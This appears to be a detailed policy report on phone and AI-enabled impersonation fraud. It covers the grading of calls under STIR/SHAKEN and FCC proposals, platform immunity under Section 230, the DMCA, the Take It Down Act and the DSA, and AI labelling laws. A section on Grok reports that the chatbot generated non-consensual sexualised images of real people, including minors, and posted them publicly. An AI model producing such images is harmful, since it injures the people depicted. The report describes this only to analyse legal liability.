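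In April 2025 the State AG Task Force (2025), which represents 51 attorneys general, sent Lingo a second notice about suspicious traffic. Lingo was still receiving traceback requests, and ZipDX had found 120 suspicious calls over six months, 91% of them to numbers on the Do Not Call registry. Lingo had signed all 120 with a C, indicating that another company had passed them on unsigned. The task force accepted that Lingo had to sign such calls. The sample is too small to measure Lingo's overall traffic, but it suggests that a carrier can stop giving calls too high a grade and still carry calls it should refuse.

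### How well carriers have performed

The FCC's May 2026 notice contains the best collection of evidence on whether carriers sign calls honestly. Most of its figures come from companies and trade groups that wrote to the agency about an earlier proposal on displaying callers' names.

Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. Among the companies that sign the most robocalls, it put the share of robocall traffic with an A at 93.4%. Numeracle argues that carriers cannot be trusted to do the vetting, a conclusion that favors its own business. The 48% also includes calls that deserved the grade. A telemarketer who ignores the Do Not Call registry but shows his own number is breaking the law, yet his carrier can properly give him an A. The figure is therefore good evidence that an A does not make a call safe, but it does not show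 that carriers misgraded nearly half of all illegal calls.

The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had received a grade of A or B. Every A was a mistake or a lie, but a carrier can properly give a B to a customer whose number it has not checked, and the association's figure combines the two grades.

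Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for carriers, provided the clearest test. It counted calls from invalid numbers, which no carrier could have verified because they cannot belong to any customer. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from such numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

Illegal traffic also seems to come from a small group of companies. In the calls ZipDX analysed, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal ones and 45 accounted for 90%. The FCC's database then listed nearly 11,000 companies. ZipDX's calls may not be typical of the whole country, but the pattern suggests that regulators could make a large difference by acting against a few dozen companies.

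Carriers do not always cut off other carriers that originate scam robocalls. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents consumers, described how companies further down the line kept accepting calls from one such carrier, SK Teleco, after repeated tracebacks had alerted them to the scam calls.

The Governance Authority, the industry organisation that oversees STIR/SHAKEN, has not been strict either. It told the FCC's staff that it had never permanently withdrawn a carrier's credential on its own initiative, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has withdrawn credentials after the FCC took action, and it says other carriers corrected their behaviour after complaints.

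The evidence shows that many carriers give calls the top grade without doing the work it requires, but none of these figures measures how many scam calls the rules have prevented. Some fraudsters may have stopped using false numbers because carriers now sign calls, and the calls they would have made from those numbers would not appear in any sample.

### Payment by volume and the resale of calls

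Numeracle attributes part of the problem to money. Originating carriers earn more when they carry more calls, whether or not the calls are honest, and a carrier that turns away a busy customer loses that income to a competitor. The FCC agrees that the hope of revenue discourages some carriers from making even basic checks on the companies that send them traffic. ZipDX says that some companies with signing credentials will accept any customer who pays.

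Honest carriers also may not know who is making a call. A carrier often sells capacity to a reseller, which may sell it to another reseller before it reaches the caller. The carrier that puts the call onto the network has to sign it, but knows only the first reseller. Resellers usually have no network equipment of their own, so they are exempt from signing, even though the last reseller deals directly with the caller.

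A similar problem arises when a customer gets a number from one company and places calls through another. The carrier signing the call can see the number but has no record of who owns it. Lingo faced both problems in New Hampshire. It had not supplied Sullivan's number, and two companies, Life and Voice Broadcasting, stood between it and Kramer.

The FCC has not settled on an explanation for the wrong grades. In its May notice, it says the "primary cause" is a lack of specific rules about what counts as verification, then in the next paragraph says the "main driver" is bad companies. The invalid numbers give more support to the second view, because all carriers work from the same loose standard and hardly need a more precise one to realise that a nonexistent number belongs to nobody. Smaller carriers may handle more resold traffic, which could account for some of the difference between 8%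 and 57%. But when a reseller provides no information about a number, the carrier has a reason to give a lower grade.

### The proposals of 2026

The FCC has responded with three sets of proposals. In the first, adopted in April, the agency asks what identifying information originating carriers should have to collect from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify, store and later recheck it.

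The May proposals are more demanding because they concern how carriers vet other carriers. The FCC justifies the difference by noting that the United States has about 471 million retail telephone connections, but each carrier accepts calls directly from relatively few companies. The current rule covers only a high volume of illegal traffic, whereas the new one would require carriers to take effective measures against all illegal calls from these companies.

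Before accepting a company's traffic, a carrier would have to collect the company's real business address, financial details, the names of anyone owning 10% or more of it, and copies of its leaders' identity documents. The carrier would also have to ask whether another carrier had refused to serve the company, speak to an owner or manager, and check the company's website for warning signs such as fake reviews or AI-generated photographs of staff. It would then monitor the company's calls and drop the company if the evidence showed that it was probably sending illegal ones.

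The same notice would settle the argument over Lingo's form, because a customer's general promise would not count as verification of a number. A carrier could instead rely on having assigned the number to the customer itself, or on a delegate certificate, a digital document in which the company that supplied the number confirms who may use it. The FCC would also bar carriers from selling better grades or lowering a customer's grade as punishment. It suggests a starting penalty of $1,000 for each wrongly graded call and $2,500 for each call that results from poor vetting of another carrier.

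The FCC proposes to close the gap created by resale by making the company that deals directly with the caller choose the grade, even if it owns no network equipment. The carrier would then sign the call with that grade. The company choosing the grade would have the best information, but also the strongest reason to please the caller. The FCC asks whether a carrier should have to sign an A when it knows nothing about the caller's right to the number. Lingo did roughly that when it relied on Life. The proposal would be safer if resellers had to obtain their own signing credentials, an option the FCC is considering, because they would then go through the same vetting as carriers and could lose the credentials for lying.

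That threat would have little effect unless credentials were withdrawn more often. The FCC therefore wants the Governance Authority to vet companies before admitting them, gather information from the Industry Traceback Group, and report quarterly on its enforcement. The FCC would also require carriers to block unsigned internet calls they receive, except emergency calls, and forbid them to deliberately route calls over older networks when a better route is available.

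In July the FCC proposed stronger filing requirements for the database and new measures to keep bad companies out of it. Related companies would each need their own entry, which would make it harder for a company to hide behind a subsidiary. The FCC also said that dialling services and call centres count as voice service providers if they supply voice communications to others over US telephone numbers. On that reading, a firm like Voice Broadcasting could have a carrier's duties as well as a reseller's.

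None of the three sets of proposals appears to have become final by early December 2026. The May rules would take effect at least a year after the FCC publishes a final version, so carriers will not have to follow them before late 2027.

In November 2026 the FCC used its existing powers to bar eight companies from US networks for failing to answer multiple traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). All other carriers had two days from 13 November to stop accepting the eight companies' calls. The government often fails to collect robocall fines, but a ban like this works even if the company pays nothing.

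However, a company can avoid this penalty by answering its emails, regardless of the calls it carries. A banned company may also return under another name. ACA International complains that this happens repeatedly, and the Industry Traceback Group has identified groups of supposedly separate carriers that appear to be one business. The risk of banned companies returning is the best argument for the tedious checks on owners and addresses in the May proposals.

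### Cost, privacy and wrongly blocked calls

The FCC expects the new duties to cost responsible carriers little, because many of them already do most of what the duties require. It doesn't estimate the total cost or how many illegal calls the rules would stop, and it asks the industry for figures on both. The potential benefit is large, since people reported losing $948 million to fraud by phone call in 2024, according to FTC data in the notice. But the rules would have to prevent a good part of those losses to justify a large expense, and nobody yet knows whether they would.

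Small companies could face the greatest burden. WISPA, a trade association for wireless internet providers, objected to an earlier suggestion that the FCC might end the resellers' exemption from signing. It argued that resellers cannot sign calls on equipment they do not control. The FCC now agrees and would keep the exemption, but would still make resellers choose the grades. INCOMPAS, another trade association, warned in 2023 that many providers' business models could make it hard for them to get a signing credential, but the FCC says it knows of no such barrier.

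Larger companies have questioned where the FCC directs its effort, and Verizon urged it to concentrate on carriers that abuse the system. ZipDX's figures support that approach, since most carriers seem to produce little of the illegal traffic. But the FCC has to find the abusers first, and some keep changing their names. Rules that apply to all carriers would give the others a reason to look for them.

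The vetting would create a privacy risk. Under the May proposals, carriers would keep identity documents, bank details and ownership records for at least four years, and thousands of companies could hold such files. A thief who stole one company's files could use them to impersonate the documents' owners, the kind of fraud the rule is meant to prevent. The FCC acknowledges the risk and asks what safeguards it should require, but has not yet proposed any. The risk would be greater under the April proposals if carriers had to collect similar documents from ordinary customers.

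Stricter grading could also stop legitimate calls. Convo runs a video relay service, in which an interpreter helps Deaf people make telephone calls. It told the FCC that its carrier planned to give these calls a C, and that other carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. Another relay company, Sorenson, wants the FCC to guarantee an A for calls from certified relay services. That would protect their users, but the FCC worries that criminals could exploit the exception.

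Cutting off a whole carrier affects many more people, because its honest customers lose their connection along with the fraudsters. A carrier might also use the rules as an excuse to drop a competitor. The FCC would require an objectively reasonable basis for refusing service and give a company five business days' notice before disconnection. ZipDX wants carriers to act faster and suggests 72 hours if a company cannot resolve a complaint. The FCC also proposes a safe harbour for carriers that make a reasonable decision to cut a company off. This would give carriers one less reason to tolerate a suspicious supplier, but it would not help a small business whose lawful calls stop because its carrier fell under suspicion.

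### The British alternative

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, considered a similar signature system and decided in February 2024 not to introduce one for the time being. It doubted that the benefits would justify the cost, and Britain was still replacing older telephone networks that cannot carry signatures. Ofcom has relied on simpler measures, such as expecting carriers to block calls from abroad that display a UK landline number, with some exceptions.

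A carrier can apply this rule without trusting anyone else's grade, so the rule avoids the main weakness in the American record. It also costs less to run than a national system of certificates. But it would probably achieve less in the United States. The American Bankers Association says most illegal calls there begin inside the country, because criminals set up American telephone companies to place them. Once the victim answers, a second connection over the internet brings in a scammer at an overseas call centre. A block at the border would miss these calls, and British carriers would face the same problem if criminals responded by setting up telephone companies in Britain.

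## The case for duties on online platforms

Fraudsters also reach people through social media posts and paid advertisements, which telephone rules do not cover. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest the findings. Millions of these advertisements had together been shown billions of times in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), though this figure does not count victims. Some of the advertisements used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment.

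Supporters of platform duties argue from figures like these that harm grows with distribution, which platforms control. Kramer's robocall required a separate call to each voter, but a single fake endorsement can reach everyone a platform shows it to.

Unlike a carrier, which doesn't listen to calls, a platform can also examine a post, remove every identical copy of it, or leave it up with a label saying it was made by AI. If the post is an advertisement, the platform can also identify the customer who paid for it. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers, much as the FCC wants carriers to vet their customers, and to exchange warnings with banks.

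Victims can usually identify the platform even when the author is unknown. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X in January 2026. The next day she discovered that Grok, X's built-in chatbot, had used the photo to generate an image of her and posted it publicly. The person who requested such an image may be anonymous and on another continent, but X has a reporting button and an address for legal papers.

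All this assumes the platform can see the content. WhatsApp cannot read messages or hear calls because they are encrypted, so to detect a cloned voice it has to rely on users' reports and suspicious patterns, such as an account that contacts hundreds of strangers.

### The fear of excessive removal

Opponents reply that a platform is a poor judge of what to remove. It has to decide quickly about posts by people it doesn't know, and it earns almost nothing from any single post. If it could be sued for leaving up the wrong one, it will delete whatever looks risky, and the people whose lawful posts it deletes will bear most of the loss.

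A federal appeals court adopted this reasoning in 1997, in a case about impersonation. Someone had posted advertisements on the online service AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received death threats and sued AOL for taking too long to delete the posts. The court ruled for AOL, reasoning that if a complaint were enough to make a platform liable, platforms would delete whatever anyone complained about, and people could silence others by complaining.

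Craigslist is the best-known example of this effect. In 2018 Congress passed a law exposing websites to more liability for sex trafficking, and within days Craigslist closed its whole American personals section, including ordinary dating ads, saying it could not take the risk. This is only one company's decision, and the closure may have stopped some trafficking, but it also removed a great deal of lawful speech.

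A California law on election deepfakes raised the same fear. It required large platforms to remove certain AI-generated election content within 72 hours of a report. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris, challenged the law, and X joined the case. They argued that it would push platforms to self-censor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Judge John Mendez ruled against the law in August 2025 on a different ground, that it violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The ruling is therefore poor evidence about how much platforms would have removed.

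### Immunity under Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the broadest protection that platforms have anywhere. It defeats a claim when three conditions hold:

- the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes almost any website or app
- the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information
- the information came from "another information content provider", such as a user.

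Section 230 immunity applies even when a platform knows about a harmful post. AOL won in Zeran v. America Online although Zeran had telephoned it repeatedly, and a platform today can usually ignore a complaint about a user's post without owing damages. A separate clause protects platforms that remove material in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or some sex trafficking claims.

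One plaintiff recently tried to use the intellectual property exception against X and xAI, the developer of Grok, over posts on X containing intimate images. The plaintiff relied on a federal statute that lets people sue over the disclosure of such images, and argued that the images were themselves intellectual property. The court disagreed because the statute protects the privacy of the person shown, regardless of who owns the copyright (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

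In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, made the immunity somewhat less valuable. A trial judge had refused Meta immunity on several claims, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed its immediate appeal in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026). A platform refused immunity must now generally defend the rest of the case before it can appeal. Meta can afford to do that, but a small forum might settle a claim it would eventually have won.

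### Notice and takedown for copyright

In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, Congress gave platforms that store users' material a safe harbour from liability for those users' copyright infringements if they meet several requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) identifies two central requirements: a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and a system for acting on copyright owners' notices.

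The procedure works as follows:

1. The copyright owner identifies the work and the infringing copy, declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swears to having authority to complain.
2. The platform removes the copy promptly and tells the user. It must also act without a notice if it learns of an infringement or of facts that make one obvious.
3. The user may send a counter-notice stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
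4. The platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued.

A platform that ignores a notice loses the safe harbour, but ignoring the notice does not in itself break the law. Since the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, platforms have had less reason to fear losing it.

The DMCA is of little use against impersonation. A woman may own the copyright in an altered photo if she took the original, but copyright does not cover her voice or face. The DMCA is relevant here because it provides many years of evidence about how platforms handle complaints.

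The largest study of that experiment is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They drew a sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them automated and sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted material plainly did not match the copyrighted work. About 28% were open to other doubts, such as possible fair use. Neither figure is a rate of wrongful removal, because a doubtful request may be valid and Google may have refused some of the requests.

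A much smaller Dutch experiment did test removals. In 2004 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom placed a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on websites hosted by ten internet providers. It then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven of the ten took the text down. Ten providers are too few to give a reliable rate, and providers may behave differently today, but most of these evidently found it easier to delete the text than to check whether it was still in copyright.

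### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made notice and takedown an obligation for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Users who publish such images may be committing a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies.

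A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement of why the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. The person shown can send the request or authorise someone else to. No court has to rule first, and the platform must comply even if it did not create the image.

The FTC enforces the duty. It treats a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice and can seek civil penalties. Victims cannot sue the platform under the Act. It is not clear whether the FTC has penalised any company for missing the deadline.

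The risk of wrongful removal is arguably higher under the Take It Down Act than under the DMCA. The Act does not require platforms to offer a counter-notice or complainants to swear to their requests, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. Platforms have 48 hours to decide whether the person shown consented, which they often cannot tell from the image. A malicious person could therefore report an adult performer's lawful work, or a politician could report an embarrassing but newsworthy picture.

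The duty has applied for only about six months, so the copyright studies remain a better guide than any figures on intimate images. They may exaggerate the danger of wrongful removal, because companies sending copyright notices in bulk make mistakes that an individual looking at one picture of herself probably would not. Wrongly removing a lawful holiday photo for a month is also a nuisance rather than the lasting damage that a fake nude can do if it stays up that long. That difference justifies a fast deadline, but a rule could still let the uploader appeal after the removal.

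The Act covers only intimate images, so it doesn't apply to scams that use a cloned voice to ask for bail money or a fake celebrity to recommend shares. Platforms would find its deadline harder to apply to fraud than to intimate images, because an advertisement for a bad investment can look much like one for a good one.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives platforms conditional immunity and also imposes duties that apply whether or not they are liable for a particular post. Under Article 6, a platform is not liable for illegal material stored by a user as long as the platform does not actually know about it. To be immune from damages claims, the platform must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge, it must act promptly to keep its immunity.

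A user's notice counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. A report of an advertisement that shows a fake finance minister and links to a fraudulent bank would probably qualify, but a complaint that a satirical video defames someone might not. The DSA also forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post, and it gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their material.

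The additional duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large. At least once a year, these companies must assess how their services could spread illegal content or cause other serious harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also assess these risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The assessment must cover risks to free expression too, so a company could not satisfy the Commission by deleting all doubtful content.

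This is why the Commission can pursue Meta without proving that Meta knew about any one advertisement. It alleges that Meta did not properly study tactics scammers used repeatedly, and changed its defences little even though four annual reports had identified the danger. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but none of that money would go to people who fell for the advertisements.

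A company can easily write a vague risk assessment, but the Commission has begun to punish that. Sarah K (2026) reports in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, published by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), that the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million partly because its assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and did not examine Temu's own service. She regards risk assessments as a central enforcement tool. The fine supports that view, but a better report does not by itself remove scams, and it is too early to say whether fewer people are losing money.

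### Whether Section 230 covers what a model generates

US federal law has no equivalent of these risk duties, so much depends on how far Section 230 extends. It was written for services that carry other people's words, so a company that generates the words, voice or picture itself may not qualify for its protection.

Whether the immunity applies depends on the definition of an information content provider, which covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". More than one party can therefore be responsible for the same item. If the company is one of them, the information no longer comes only from "another" provider, and the company can lose its immunity.

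Courts have had to read this definition narrowly, because almost every website does something to its users' posts and a broad reading would leave little immunity. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit applied the material-contribution test, under which a site becomes a provider if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them on that basis. The court denied it immunity for those questions and answers, but allowed immunity for an open comments box where users wrote what they liked.

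The Consumer Federation of America uses this test in its complaint about Speechify. It argues that Speechify is at least partly responsible for the audio its model creates, because the user uploads only a few seconds of someone's voice and the model generates the longer speech. The federation also relies on *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. On this second theory, Speechify's failure to check consent is a fault in its own product, and the claim does not treat the company as a publisher.

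Speechify could answer that the user supplied everything that made the recording fraudulent. He chose the victim, uploaded the grandson's voice and typed the request for bail money into a text box much like the one on Roommates.com. On this view, the software only carried out his instructions, as a word processor would. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* suggests chatbot companies might make a related argument, that their products only "remix" information from the training data. It says this defense should fail if a plaintiff can show that the false statement never existed before the chatbot produced it.

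Speechify's claim to immunity depends largely on what makes the recording unlawful. If a swindler has one of its stock voices read out a false tax demand, the lie is in his script, and the claim is fairly good. In a bail scam, the claim is weaker because the deception also depends on sounding like the grandson, and the model produced that resemblance. The claim is weaker still for the Obama simulator, because Speechify itself chose whose voice to offer.

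The argument from *Lemmon* seems weaker because a bail scam harms people through what the recording tells them, whereas the speed filter was dangerous regardless of what anyone wrote in a message. The complaint also quotes the clause of Section 230 that preserves state laws consistent with it, but omits the next sentence, which bars liability under inconsistent ones. The quoted clause cannot settle whether a state case against Speechify is consistent with Section 230.

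Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it should not protect generative AI. But judges interpret the law's text rather than its sponsors' later opinions. The closest rulings so far concern Meta's advertisements.

On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, in California, decided two cases about fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck*, victims alleged that scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, a tool that generates text and pictures to promote an advertiser's message. The judge refused to apply Section 230 because the victims alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the false statements, even if the scammers had given it the idea. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, stresses that this was enough to raise a dispute about material contribution, though the judge did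 not find that Meta had contributed.

In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that scammers had used their likenesses in false endorsements and that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people. The judge ruled for Meta, holding that its tools were neutral and that the scammers alone had chosen to impersonate the plaintiffs. Together, the rulings expose a platform to liability for helping to write a fake endorsement, but not for showing it to millions of people. That distinction fits the wording of Section 230, but supporters of platform duties attribute most of the harm to distribution.

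A judge dismissed *Bouck* in June. He accepted Meta's argument that if it had helped make the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal law bars many class actions of that kind under state law. A second judge followed his ruling in two similar cases in July. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes this as a familiar trap, in which the argument that defeats the immunity also defeats the claim. The securities law would not protect a voice-cloning company sued by the victim of a bail scam, but the victim would still need a valid claim, such as negligence.

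Platforms have kept their protection when using AI in other ways. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court held that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. A judge may have to treat neighbouring posts differently. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) considers a case where X spreads a fake video and users ask Grok underneath whether it is real. X is an ordinary host of the video, but Grok's answer is new text.

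### Sexualised images made with Grok

These distinctions are especially hard to apply to Grok because its developer, xAI, and the platform, X, belong to one group. xAI bought X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. A user could tag Grok beneath someone's photo on X and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. In December 2025 X opened image generation to all its users, and many told Grok to undress the people in the photos. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January.

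CCDH estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents this figure as a minimum, which an estimate does not support, but the nature of the problem would be the same unless the true number were far lower.

European regulators have approached the group mainly as a platform. On 26 January, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it should have sent a special report before doing so (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The provisions at issue are in Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA (SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*). Because the investigation is about how X managed its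 service, the Commission does not have to show that X made the images, or that X has lost its Article 6 immunity, which concerns individual posts, for any of them.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to cover it. The Commission had still not decided its DSA case against X by 3 December. She also wonders whether Europe needed its new ban on AI "nudification" tools when it could have enforced the DSA. The DSA case, however, is about what X allowed onto its platform, while the AI Act's ban applies to the maker of an image tool even if users share the results elsewhere.

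In Britain, the legal gap between platforms and developers has already limited an investigation. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images, but not xAI for creating illegal ones with the separate Grok app. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, opened a case against both companies because data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data, including developers.

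Ofcom's own case remains open. Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports, and Ofcom narrowed its investigation to the duties on illegal content. It had made no provisional finding on those duties. It could fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

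American plaintiffs have sued the developer instead. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California on 23 January, names two xAI companies and bases its claims on Grok as their product, even though it describes images posted publicly on X. Suing xAI makes sense under Section 230 because Grok generated the images. X, if sued, could have argued that xAI, a separate company, was "another information content provider". No court appears to have decided whether a company can make that argument about another company in its own group.

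Three Tennessee teenagers filed another suit against xAI in March, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the suit to test the limits of Section 230, but the class action had not reached the Section 230 question by the summer. KQED reported that xAI was asking the judge to move the case to Texas, as X's terms of use require, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. California's attorney general was also investigating.

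The clearest early result comes from Minnesota, where a law in force since 1 August lets the state fine companies $500,000 per violation for enabling people to make AI nudes of real people. xAI sued on free-speech grounds. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited until just before the law took effect to challenge it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later, and xAI has given notice of an appeal. The law treats xAI as the supplier of a tool, so the state does not have to show that anyone posted an image.

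Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's own website in June, despite the restrictions introduced in January. The Take It Down Act's deadline was in force by then, but it starts only when a victim sends a request, and it would apply only if Grok's website counted as a forum for users' content. SpaceX told investors that its legal risks connected with Grok exceeded the equivalent of €460 million.

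A platform's duties cannot prevent harm from images that are never shared on it. One plaintiff in the California class action alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, so the platform had nothing to remove, and only a safeguard in the image generator could have stopped him.

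## The case for sharing duties and losses across the chain

A safeguard in an image generator does not stop someone who runs an open-weight model, and telephone rules do not stop someone who calls through WhatsApp. Supporters of shared duties expect such gaps to remain because no check stops everyone.

They also argue that because developers, resellers, carriers and platforms each hold different information, the law should give each one the duty that only it can perform.

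Hilbert (2026), a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, gives the broadest version of this idea in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. He traces an AI system's output back through a series of human decisions: what the model should optimise, how to train it, where to deploy it, what to ask it, and whether to act when it causes harm. He writes that everyone involved in these decisions "bears a duty of care". In his account, a party's responsibility grows with how specifically it intended the result and how well it could have foreseen it.

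In most of Hilbert's examples, an AI system harmed people without anyone intending it. In voice fraud the user intends the harm, so Hilbert's method would give the user the largest share, and the companies a smaller share if their safeguards were inadequate. But his chain includes only those who build, deploy and use the AI, so it leaves out the carrier.

Several checks can stop more scams than one. If a developer, a carrier and a bank each stopped 70% of the scams that reached them, and their failures were unrelated, only 2.7% of scams would get past all three. Real failures are probably related, because a fraudster who can get round a consent check may also know how to get a respectable telephone number. More checks also mean more honest customers are wrongly stopped. If each company wrongly stopped 1% of them, almost 3% would be stopped at least once.

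Precautions are easier to share than losses. A developer and a carrier can each have its own duty, and a regulator can fine either one regardless of what the other did. But a loss is a fixed sum, so the law needs a rule for dividing it. If a victim loses $10,000, every dollar the carrier repays is a dollar that the developer, the bank or the victim doesn't have to bear.

### California's labelling duties

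Labelling laws are the clearest examples of shared precautions. They are meant to keep information about a file's origin attached to it from when a model creates the file until someone sees or hears it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the state's AI Transparency Act to platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers before the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Another amendment, SB 1000, rewrote the developers' duties on 30 September.

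Under the text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), a developer must put a hidden label in any image, video or audio that its system creates or substantially alters, as far as technically feasible. The label names the developer, the system and its version, and includes the time and a unique identifier. The developer must also offer a free tool for checking whether its system made a particular file.

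These duties originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, so a small voice-cloning site open to Californians must now comply. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029, which may help people who use a voice clone because they have lost their own voice. A developer that falsely claims the exemption faces a $50,000 penalty.

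The rule for licensees, which can include resellers, has also changed. In August a developer had to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer had disabled the hidden label, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Now the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A customer that receives a warning has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must tell the developer which it did. Otherwise, the developer must report the customer to the state's attorney general.

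This gives a careless reseller a chance to correct a mistake without losing its business. However, the developer has to act only if it knows about the change. SB 1000 expressly exempts it from monitoring or investigating its licensees, and a developer that does neither will rarely have anything to report.

The remaining duties have not started. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users must look for origin data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must show users what they find and must not knowingly remove it. From the same date, sites that offer models for download must not knowingly offer one that fails to add the hidden label. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in a similar label for genuine recordings and switch it on by default.

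California deals with open-weight models mainly through the duty on hosting sites. This may keep unlabelled models off well-known sites, but someone who has downloaded a compliant model can still delete the labelling code on their own computer, and the developer will probably never find out.

The Act does little about telephone calls, because its definition of a platform excludes telecommunications services. If the current version had been in force in January 2024, it would have required ElevenLabs to label the fake Biden recording but would not have required any carrier to check for the label.

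One clause might even obstruct other safeguards. It bars a developer from requiring personal information for access to its system beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Read literally, it would stop a voice-cloning company from requiring names, card details or consent recordings, since all are personal information. It would also make ordinary paid subscriptions difficult, so a court may well prefer a narrower reading.

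The penalty for breaking the Act is $5,000 per violation, and for developers, large platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation. State and local government lawyers collect the penalties, so a person deceived by an unlabelled recording gets none of the money.

### China's labelling duties

Four Chinese government agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect that September. They add app stores and users to the chain:

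- A company that generates content must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Content that could mislead the public also needs a label people can notice, which for audio may be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm.
- An app store must ask whether an app generates AI content and, if it does, check the developer's labelling materials.
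- A user who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so.
- A platform must check the metadata of what users post and tell viewers what it finds.

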